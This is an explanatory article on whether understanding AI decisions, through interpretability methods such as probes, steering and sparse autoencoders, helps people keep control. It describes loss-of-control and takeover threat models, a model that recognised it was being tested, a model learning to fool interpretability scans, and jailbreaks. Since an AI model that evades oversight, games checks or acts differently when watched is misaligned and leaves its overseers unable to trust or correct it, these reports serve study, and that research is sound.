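# Understanding why machines decide as they do, as a safeguard against loss of control

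## What do "control" and "understanding a decision" mean?

Understanding why machines decide as they do is one proposed safeguard against losing control of artificial intelligence (AI). The argument, which writers have made since 1960, is that people can correct or stop a machine only if they know why it made its decisions and what follows from them. It matters more as organisations pass more decisions to software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts credit scoring, medical diagnosis, hiring and autonomous driving among the areas where machine-learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, decide with less and less human supervision. CSET adds that many laws and institutions assume somebody can give a reason when a decision harms a person, for example when a job candidate sues for discrimination or a soldier faces a court-martial,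 but a machine may be unable to give one.

The argument relies on two terms that people use loosely, "control" and "understanding a decision". Much of the disagreement about the argument depends on what these terms mean.

### What control takes

Control means different things in different trades. A military commander's control is authority over subordinates, while a control engineer adjusts an input to make an output behave as desired. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which can apply to a person, a company or a country. This definition starts from what people want to get done and does not require a controller and a controlled object. For example, a farmer who brings in a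 great harvest but cannot cook will stay hungry, because controlling his crops is not enough to achieve his goal of eating.

Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Nobody can be in control of winning the lottery honestly, because a lucky win is not a reliable one, and a goal that breaks the laws of physics cannot be achieved at all. Chin and colleagues leave it to whoever sets the goal to decide how reliable is reliable enough. An engineer may want equipment to run within its limits 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller may only want to arrive, barring something extraordinary.

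Chin and colleagues also distinguish the *entity*, which sets goals, from the *system* it uses to reach them. An office manager who wants the rooms at 20°C, give or take two degrees, is an entity, and the thermostat and heating are her system. AI is usually part of the system, but they allow that an AI whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed can also count as an entity, whether or not it is conscious.

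To be in control, an entity must meet four requirements. One is that it can set goals and also reset them. A tourist caught in heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or call off the trip. Giving up a smaller goal, such as following his original route, may save a larger one, such as the holiday.

The entity's system must also run a *control loop* of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, then reads the temperature again, so each reading reflects the effect of the last action. Any part of the loop can fail while the others work. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, the readings became unreliable, and the crew eventually lost the aircraft. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed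 her, but its software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path.

Another term is *requisite variety*, which comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). It means enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances the environment produces. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. A powerful heater also lacks it if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year or if someone has set it never to run at full power, though in the second case the capacity exists and the settings prevent its use.

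The remaining requirement is *goal alignment*. When a system contains smaller systems, or people with their own goals, those goals must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery driver who steals the truck and its contents is in control of his own goals, but the delivery company has lost control of its own. The goals need to agree only where they affect each other, so it doesn't matter to the company's control if the driver also wants to learn the guitar in his spare time.

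Understanding is part of the control loop. Chin and colleagues draw on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which they read as saying that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment it is trying to influence, because otherwise it cannot tell what its actions will do. The model must capture the features necessary for control, which may be far fewer than all the environment's features. The same holds for the decision-maker's own subsystems. When a bank gives its lending decisions to a program, the bank runs a second loop over the program, in which someone watches its decisions, judges whether it is going wrong, and changes it or switches it off if so. Knowing why the program decides as it does helps with both the watching and the judging.

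Understanding a decision is no substitute for being able to intervene. A truck driver may know that he ought to brake and still react too late, or press the pedal and find that the brakes have failed. The people who understand a risk may also not be the ones who decide what to do about it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk that its rubber seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, launched it anyway. The definition does not settle how often people who understand an AI system lack the means to stop it, which has to be answered with evidence.

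Under this approach, people are in control only with respect to a particular goal and system. Chin and colleagues write control as a function f(*g*, *s*), which equals yes if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably reach it. The answer may be yes for one goal and no for another, even when the second is a step towards the first. Had the iceberg opened only four of the Titanic's watertight compartments instead of five, the crew would have failed to keep those compartments dry but probably still have sailed to New York. So anyone who claims that people have lost control to AI needs to specify which people, and control of what.

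### Loss of control and takeover

If control means setting goals and achieving them, people can lose it without any machine gaining it. Air Canada's chatbot promised customers discounts that company policy did not allow, so the airline lost some control over its own pricing. A court that cannot cope with large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence has also lost some control. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control does not require anything like superintelligence and has been possible for a long time.

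Most writers on AI risk mean something much narrower by "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, defines it as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them in that way, and people would have to deploy them where they have the opportunity. The usual worry about propensity is *misalignment*, a system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control in almost the same way, but requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

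Definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be permanent. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions from research, government and industry and found no consensus. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not clearly treat the loss as irreversible, while several expert statements do. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They then divided the range into "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, difficult and perhaps costly to contain) and "strict" loss of control (maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction).

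*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators might detect loss of control from public sources, also treats it as a matter of degree. At the mild end, even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies. The study cites a more practical test from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank: whether the human operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state.

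There is another difference that bears more directly on understanding. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developer's point of view, and for them control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Prediction is part of the definition here. A developer who cannot tell what a system will do next has, on this view, already lost control of it, even if it never does any harm. For Chin and colleagues the same ignorance would be one weakness in the loop, and whether it costs anyone a goal depends on the rest. (Prediction is also a weaker demand than understanding, since people can often predict what a thing will do without knowing why.)

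Uuk and colleagues also describe a distinction from the previous year's edition of the international report. In *active* loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, the systems don't resist, but people delegate important decisions to them out of trust or because competitors are doing so, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. Poor understanding is the mechanism of the passive form. In the active form, better understanding might show people what a system was doing, but they would still have to stop it.

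Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or in which those systems keep people from achieving their goals. It comes in degrees, and people can sometimes recover from it. *Takeover* is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain the power to override human decisions, either suddenly or by slowly coming to dominate an economy or its infrastructure. Experts disagree widely about how likely the extreme outcomes are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

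### A loan decision, worked through

"Understanding a decision" covers both its *rationale* and its *impact*, which people easily confuse. The rationale is the inputs, internal steps and aims that actually produced the decision. The impact is what the decision, or many decisions together, does in the world.

Suppose a lender scores each applicant with this formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in work

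Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars, and a score of 5 or more passes. One applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 2, and has worked for one year. Her score is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

| Input | Her value | Contribution to the score | Change that would, alone, bring her to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | +8 | a rise to 5 |
| Debt | 2 | −6 | a fall to 1⅓ |
| Years in work | 1 | +1 | a rise to 3 |

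This is a complete rationale. She fell short by 2 points, her debt lowered her score by 6, and with a debt of 1 she would have scored 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 and passed. Anyone can check this by hand, and the lender can predict the formula's result for the next applicant.

Even so, "why did you refuse me?" has more than one correct answer. A successful applicant with her income and her year in work but a debt of 1 differs from her only in debt. Another successful applicant, with her debt and her year in work but an income of 6, scores 7 and differs from her only in income. Both explanations are true, and the lender chooses which one to give her because the formula doesn't determine it.

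Some other explanations would be false. The lender's clerk might tell her that she has too little in savings, and she might be satisfied with that, since lenders do care about savings. But the formula doesn't include savings. If she had ten times as much in the bank, with the same income, debt and years in work, her score would still be 3. A *faithful* explanation names the real causes of a decision, while a merely *plausible* one sounds right to the person who hears it. We can tell them apart by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. Her satisfaction with the explanation isn't evidence either way.

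An explanation can also be half-faithful. "You have not been in work long enough" refers to a real input, but if she reapplied with one more year in work and nothing else changed, she would score 4 and the lender would refuse her again.

The lender cannot learn the impact of the refusal on her from the formula. She may do without the money, or she may borrow 10,000 dollars from a more expensive lender. If she borrows and applies again a year later, her debt is 3, she has two years in work, and her score is 8 − 9 + 2 = 1. The refusal has helped make her look like a worse applicant than before. A lender who studied only the formula would see a poor risk correctly turned away twice. Chin and colleagues single out this kind of feedback when they argue that a good decision must account for its future effects as well as its immediate ones, because otherwise the decision-maker may keep reinforcing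 the outcome it wanted to avoid.

Other effects appear only across many decisions. The formula favours people with long careers, so it will turn away many young people, and recent immigrants too if the lender counts only years of work in the country. If every lender in a city adopts it, the people it refuses cannot borrow from any of them. The formula also does not show whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the lender never finds out because it never lent to them.

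Conversely, a regulator who had never seen the formula could learn a good deal about its impact by counting refusals by age group, while knowing nothing of its rationale. To keep control, people generally need to know something of both. They can use the impact to check whether they are getting what they wanted, and the rationale to help work out what to change if they are not. The rationale may also reveal problems that have not yet appeared in the figures.

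### Why a neural network allows no such reading

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot. A lender could make its formula a black box by keeping it secret, but an outsider who could submit invented applications and see the scores could work out the formula by changing one input at a time. If cutting the debt from 2 to 1 raises the score from 3 to 6, each unit of debt lowers the score by 3 points. If the outsider knows that the formula is a weighted sum, four applications are enough to recover it, one as a starting point and one more for each input.

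Much early AI software was readable in a similar way. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. People could recognise those rules because people had written them.

Most of today's leading general-purpose AI systems are *neural networks*, and nobody wrote the rules they follow. A network consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each connection between units has a strength, or *weight*. Developers train the network on an enormous number of examples. When it makes a mistake, a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes that the network discovers its own features in the data. In an image model, the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers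 might combine these into faces. Programmers neither choose these features nor label them.

A small change to the loan formula shows why this makes the reading fail. Suppose the program first calculates income minus twice the debt, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and uses that number as part of the score. Many networks contain a step of this kind in each unit. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the number is 2, and raising income by 1 makes it 3. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 2, the number is zero, and raising income by 1 leaves it at zero. How much income counts now depends on the debt. The table above would need redrawing for each applicant, and a change that got one approved might do nothing for the next.

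A person can still make sense of one such number, and might call it "spare income". A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights. Its units take their inputs from other units through many layers, and the network's input is text, without separate entries for income or debt. The developer has every weight on file, so secrecy is not the main obstacle. Reading the first billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader would find nothing that looked like a reason.

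Testing from outside also has limits, because different reasons can produce the same behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. Its behaviour in training fitted the aim "get the coin", but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. No number of tests with the coin in its usual place would have revealed the mistake. For a general-purpose system, nobody can list every condition that might need to be changed in testing, which is one motive for *interpretability*, the research that tries to read a model's reasons from its internal workings.

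## Why would knowing a machine's reasons help people control it?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made the argument at a meeting of American scientists in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against a belief he found common among the public, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who believed this concluded that they could always step in and correct a machine they had made.

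He conceded that people will perhaps eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he warned that they may understand it too late to criticise it usefully, because machines work much faster than people, who may only work out how a machine did a task long after it has finished. To prevent disasters, he wrote, human understanding should in general develop "pari passu" with the machine's performance, meaning at the same pace. He compared the problem to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

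Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). A simple program scored each possible move by adding up quantities such as the value of the pieces and how freely they could move, each multiplied by a weight. A learning version also stopped from time to time to calculate which weights best matched the games that had ended in a win, then played on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People had chosen the quantities but not the final weights, and he concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

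A surprising move in checkers does no harm, but Norbert Wiener expected armed forces to use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons. These machines would have to learn from war games, since real push-button war would probably wipe out humanity before they had enough experience. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

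Wiener separated the ability to act from the information needed to act well. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, a person may have a working off switch and not know when to use it. The owner of an automated bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

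He recognized that people sometimes cannot step in, because the machine acts too fast and the action cannot be undone. They then need to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. So his demand that people's understanding keep pace with the machine applies mainly where they rely on intervening while it runs.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had built a checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he insisted that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. The dispute reached the newspapers. Freethink's *AI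 doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reprints a 1960 page headed with IBM experts' assurance that electronic brains were no threat.

Samuel was right that a checkers program has no will, but the argument he was answering doesn't depend on the machine having one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, and he goes bankrupt anyway. The difficulty lies in Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions. A programmer can write the rule that derives the weights without knowing which weights it will derive, so intentions that originate with him can still surprise him.

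In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's and still called Wiener's later worries almost paranoid and largely unjustified, pointing to the large contribution that computers had made. His case was fair in 1981, when people still wrote most programs as explicit instructions, but it is weaker for neural networks, whose rules nobody wrote.

### From speed to opacity

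Wiener worried mostly about speed. Later writers have worried more that people could not find a machine's reasons even with plenty of time. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, discussed a program that played a chess endgame from a gigantic table of stored moves. Such a program can play perfectly and still leave a watching human with no idea why it chose a move. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) reproduces extracts in which Michie asked what would happen if a system like this managed a factory, transport or defence. He thought the problem would become globally important in air traffic control, air defence and nuclear power.

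*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, gives the example of a bank programmer whose loan program changes its own criteria as it learns, until she no longer knows what they are. She may suspect that it has begun to take interest rates into account, but to check she would have to go through thousands of its recommendations, and that would test only the one pattern she thought of. The book concludes that control over what the program tests for has passed from the programmer to the program. The bank can still limit its lending or switch the program off, so it keeps control of some goals even though it has lost control of the criteria.

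The computer scientist Dan Weld told Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, that understanding and trusting machines was "the key problem to solve" in AI safety. Weld and Bansal (2018) wrote in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that an intelligible system should make clear which factors caused its action, so that users can predict what it would have done in a different situation. They also wanted users to be able to control the system by interacting with it.

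The best-known recent version of this argument is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He compared training a model to growing a plant, and said that people's failure to understand the result was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He attributed many of AI's risks, including hidden aims and misuse, to this opacity.

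Amodei also repeated Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with machines' abilities. He thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, which might be too late, although Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei has a commercial stake in the argument, since he said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage, but he also urged competitors to invest in it.

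### Five ways that reasons could help

Knowing a system's reasons can help people predict what it will do in cases that nobody has tried. Weld's example is a program that has learned to recognise dogs only from photographs of brown and black ones. It may classify a white dog as "not a dog" with high confidence. Developers can program a system to request human help when its confidence is low, but that would not catch this mistake. As with the agent trained to collect a coin, more tests on familiar cases would not reveal the problem. Someone who knew that the program relied on dark fur could predict the mistake before any white dog appeared.

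Knowing a machine's reasons can also show people that it is getting the right answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

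They explain the fault with a test for knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a viewer watches Roger Federer win the Wimbledon final on television, unaware that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's match. Federer then wins this year too. Her belief that he won this year's final is true, but she would have believed it even if he had lost. The program's correct answers have the same weakness, and a supervisor who checked only the answers would not notice it. A reason can also matter even if it never leads to a wrong answer. A lender that refuses an applicant a loan because of her surname treats her unfairly, even if she could not have repaid it.

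The case for looking inside a system is strongest when the system may have hidden aims. Developers can question a model and watch how it behaves, but Amodei points out that this is unreliable evidence when they are looking for deceit. He compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Anthropic ran an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the teams knew there was a flaw to find and might have found it without the tools.

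Knowing the cause of a problem helps people fix more than the symptom. A developer who saw the mistake about the white dog could add some pictures of white dogs, but the program might then fail on a spotted dog. If she knew that the program was relying on colour, she could add pictures of dogs of every colour. Weld told Davey that the aim was to find the mistakes in a system's reasoning, understand why it makes them, and then work to correct them.

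Amodei hopes for something similar with jailbreaks, the tricks users play to get information that a model's makers want it to withhold. Developers currently discover each trick by trying it. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has, they might be able to block the tricks systematically. He imagines developers working like a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and then scans again. But he warns them against training a model directly on the scan results, because the model could learn to produce a clean scan while keeping the problem, and the scan would no longer be an independent check.

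Finally, knowing a machine's reasons can give other people evidence to act on, which matters because the person who discovers a danger often cannot deal with it alone. Amodei doubted that AI companies would slow down to reduce risk, given how much money was at stake, but thought that compelling evidence of danger might make it possible. When he wrote, he did not think such evidence existed, and he considered interpretability the most likely source of it. If researchers looked inside the models and found nothing alarming, that would also be evidence that the danger was smaller than feared. Evidence about a machine's reasons also matters when people want to know who is responsible for a harmful decision.

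### Who answers for the decision

Responsibility is central to *meaningful human control*, a term that came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. The principle is that humans should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven objected that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what this meant, and proposed one with two necessary conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

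Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The program that detected snow did not respond to the relevant facts. By one account, neither did a British naval system in the Falklands War, which classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type, although Argentina had fired it.

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, to meet two demands:

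- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

The name comes from the way people assign blame to a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. The same reasoning can trace responsibility to someone other than the person at the controls. A pilot ought to check before he flies that his aircraft's systems will let him do what he may have to do. If he did check and the systems still prevented him from doing it, the responsibility may trace back to their designers.

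Tracing can fail even when the makers know a system's limits well. In one of the paper's examples, the programmers know what a weapon cannot do but assume that deciding when to use it is the commanders' job. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and here there is no such person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the condition is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame, because it ensures that somebody is able and motivated to step in beforehand.

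The theory of meaningful human control supports the argument for understanding, though less directly than it first seems. Its tracing condition requires a person to understand the system's capabilities and effects, which she can often do without knowing the reason for each decision. A general might know from trials that a drone confuses tractors with tanks, and keep it away from farmland, without knowing why it confuses them. The tracking condition depends more on reasons, because people must be able to verify that the system responds to the right things, and a record of correct answers cannot establish that. The theory also uses "control" in its own sense, in which a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to get exactly the result he wants has it under meaningful human control and is to blame for what it does.

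### Four steps that must all succeed

Understanding a system's reasons can prevent harm only if a true account of those reasons exists, a supervisor (the person whose job is to watch the system) understands it, someone with authority decides to act, and the action comes in time and works. Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows what each step involves.

| Step | In the bottle factory | Four equal steps | One weak step |
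|---|---|---|---|
| A true account of the reasons exists | The program raises output and takes no account of sales | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A supervisor grasps it | The manager realises that bottles will pile up | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Someone with authority decides to act | The owner orders a halt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The action comes in time and works | Production stops while he is still solvent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All four succeed | The factory survives | 0.41 | 0.05 |

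The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each one is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that the steps before it have succeeded. If A stands for a true account, G for the supervisor's grasp of it, D for the decision and W for an action that works, the chance that all four succeed is

P(A) × P(G given A) × P(D given A and G) × P(W given A, G and D).

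If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier steps have succeeded, a true account of the machine's reasons exists in 80 cases out of 100. A supervisor understands it in 64 of those cases, someone decides to act in about 51, and the action works in about 41. The whole sequence therefore fails more often than it succeeds, even though each step looks fairly dependable. If a true account exists in only 10 cases out of 100 and the other three steps are just as reliable as before, the action works in about 5.

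The result can never be higher than the weakest step. In the column with one weak step, making the other three perfect would raise the result only from 0.05 to 0.10, while raising the weak step from 0.1 to 0.8 would bring it to 0.41. Better explanations therefore help little if nobody has the authority to act on them, and a well-staffed control room helps little if the explanations are false.

Because the probabilities are conditional, multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. But we have to measure each one under the right conditions. For example, we need to know how often managers act on a true warning that a supervisor has understood, not how often they act on warnings in general. Improving one step can also make another less likely to succeed. A longer investigation may produce a more accurate account but leave less time to use it, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

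### Sufficient, necessary, or one layer among several

People who say that we must understand AI to control it may mean that understanding is enough for control, that it is necessary for control, or that it is one useful safeguard among others. These claims need different evidence, and a case that refutes one may not refute the others.

None of these writers claims that understanding a machine is enough to control it. Amodei acknowledges a gap between identifying every concept and mechanism inside a model and putting that knowledge to practical use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon can be outside meaningful human control even when its creators know its capabilities and limits. Weld and Bansal come closest, but only because their description of an intelligible system includes the user's ability to control it.

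Liu and Xu state most plainly that understanding is necessary. They say that people can intervene effectively only when they can understand how an AI system makes its decisions. Wiener comes close to this view, but he says it holds "in general" and makes an exception for machines whose purpose people have got right in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also make understanding a necessary condition, but they mean understanding what the system can do and one's own responsibility for it. Samuel holds that a machine's intentions are only the programmer's, in which case there is nothing further to find out and the question hardly arises. The claim that understanding is necessary is the easiest of the three to refute, since one clear case of people reliably controlling something whose reasons they do not know would be enough.

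Amodei and Weld treat understanding as one safeguard among several. Amodei says in a note to his essay that interpretability is not meant to be the only way to reduce risk, and he wants developers to use it alongside the methods they use to train models to behave. Weld told Davey that he would also have systems ask for human approval before carrying out unusual plans. A person might refuse such a plan without knowing how the system arrived at it. According to Davey, people may never understand these systems completely.

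The calculation changes on this view, because people can fail to understand a system and still control it. Suppose that another safeguard, such as a strict limit on what a system can reach, prevents half of all disasters by itself and fails independently of the four steps. People then avoid disaster in about 70 cases out of 100 if the chance that all four steps succeed is 0.41, and in about 53 if that chance is 0.05. The other safeguard would have prevented 50 disasters anyway, so understanding prevents about 20 more in the first case and 3 more in the second. These figures are invented, like the others, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, since a system that could deceive its supervisors might also get around its limits.

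## Can a model's reasons be read from its inner workings?

Acting on a machine's reasons requires a true account of them, and the most direct way to seek one is to look inside the machine while it works. When a language model processes text, each of its units outputs a number. Researchers call the list of numbers from one layer an *activation*. They can record every activation, change any number in it and run the model again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. This lets them apply the test from the loan example by changing a supposed cause, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the decision changes. But an activation in a large model has thousands of unlabeled numbers, so researchers first have to work out what to change.

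### Probes and steering

Suppose researchers want to know when a model is lying. They collect some statements that they know to be lies and some that they know to be honest, record the activation *a* for each, and fit a small classifier, which they call a *linear probe*:

p = σ(w · a + b)

The term w · a multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability p. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is near 1 for the lies and near 0 for the honest statements. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to a 0.82 probability of a lie. The activation (0.5, 1) gives a total of −1, or a probability of 0.27.

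Probes take little enough compute to run on every answer. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses them as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. But researchers can build a probe only for something they have thought of and have examples of. If all the lies in their collection came from role-play, the probe may have learned to detect role-play, just as the program that sorted wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow. And a probe that works shows only that the information is somewhere in the activation, not that the model uses it. A lender's computer may store each applicant's savings, and a probe on its memory could read them, although the formula never uses them.

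*Steering* tests whether the model does use the information. Researchers average the activations from prompts that have some property, subtract the average from prompts that lack it, and get a direction v. They then add a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α weakens it. Amodei recalls "Golden Gate Claude", a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers strengthened the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

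A more serious use came in the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda (2025) about his team's work at Google DeepMind, describes it as an influence on his plans. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour found none, but the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. The researchers took the activation for a prompt like "you're in a test", subtracted the one for "you are talking to a real user", and removed the resulting direction while the model ran. The model then behaved less as if it were in a test, and the tests became informative again.

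The score was accurate, but the natural interpretation of it was wrong. People hope to catch this sort of mistake by knowing a model's reasons. Nanda also drew a less flattering lesson for his field. The result came from a subtraction, and the ambitious work of the previous years, which aimed at a near-complete understanding of a network, had contributed nothing to it.

Steering can also mislead. A large α pushes the activation to values that never occur in ordinary use, and a model may change its behaviour because the push has disrupted it. Researchers therefore compare the result with a push of the same size in a random direction. Even a clean result shows only that the model can respond to the direction. To test whether the model was relying on it, researchers remove the direction from an ordinary run.

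### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering start from a concept someone already has in mind. To find out what else is in a model, researchers first tried reading its units, or *neurons*, one at a time, but in language models this mostly failed. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny one-layer language model, and a human rater gave its median neuron 0 out of 14 for how well its responses could be explained. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things *polysemantic*.

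The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value is −1 whether B or C is present at strength 2, so telling them apart also requires the second neuron's value.

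A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller program that tries to recover such directions without anyone telling it what they are. It has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long list of strengths f, one for each candidate concept or *feature*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The columns of W₂ are the directions of the features. Training adjusts the tables of weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants to minimise

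‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every feature in use and so forces the program to describe each activation with only a few. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and a worse reconstruction. If the encoder has found the three directions above and the constants are zero, it behaves like this:

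| Concepts present, each at strength 2 | Activation | Strengths found for A, B, C | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1.73) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| C | (−1, −1.73) | 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1.73) |
| A and B | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |

When a concept occurs alone, the encoder identifies it and its strength exactly. When A and B occur together, it identifies both but gives them half their true strength, because they partly cancel each other out in the activation. So the method depends on only a few concepts occurring at a time.

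Anthropic used it to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and had another AI system label each one. Amodei mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

A feature with a sensible label is weaker evidence of a model's reasons than it looks. When researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the usual summary scores did not reliably distinguish the resulting features from those of a trained network. Some of the structure an autoencoder finds may already be in the text. *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, also found autoencoders worse than simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary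 on the field's disputes, cites this result along with the complaint that advanced methods often do no better than simple analysis of the data.

Google DeepMind had a similar experience. Nanda says his team spent most of 2024 on autoencoders. They spent the first half of the year trying to improve the autoencoders' reconstruction scores, and he feels he learned little from that. The team then looked at what autoencoders were useful for. Probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but autoencoders were rather good at providing ideas when researchers did not know what was going on in a model.

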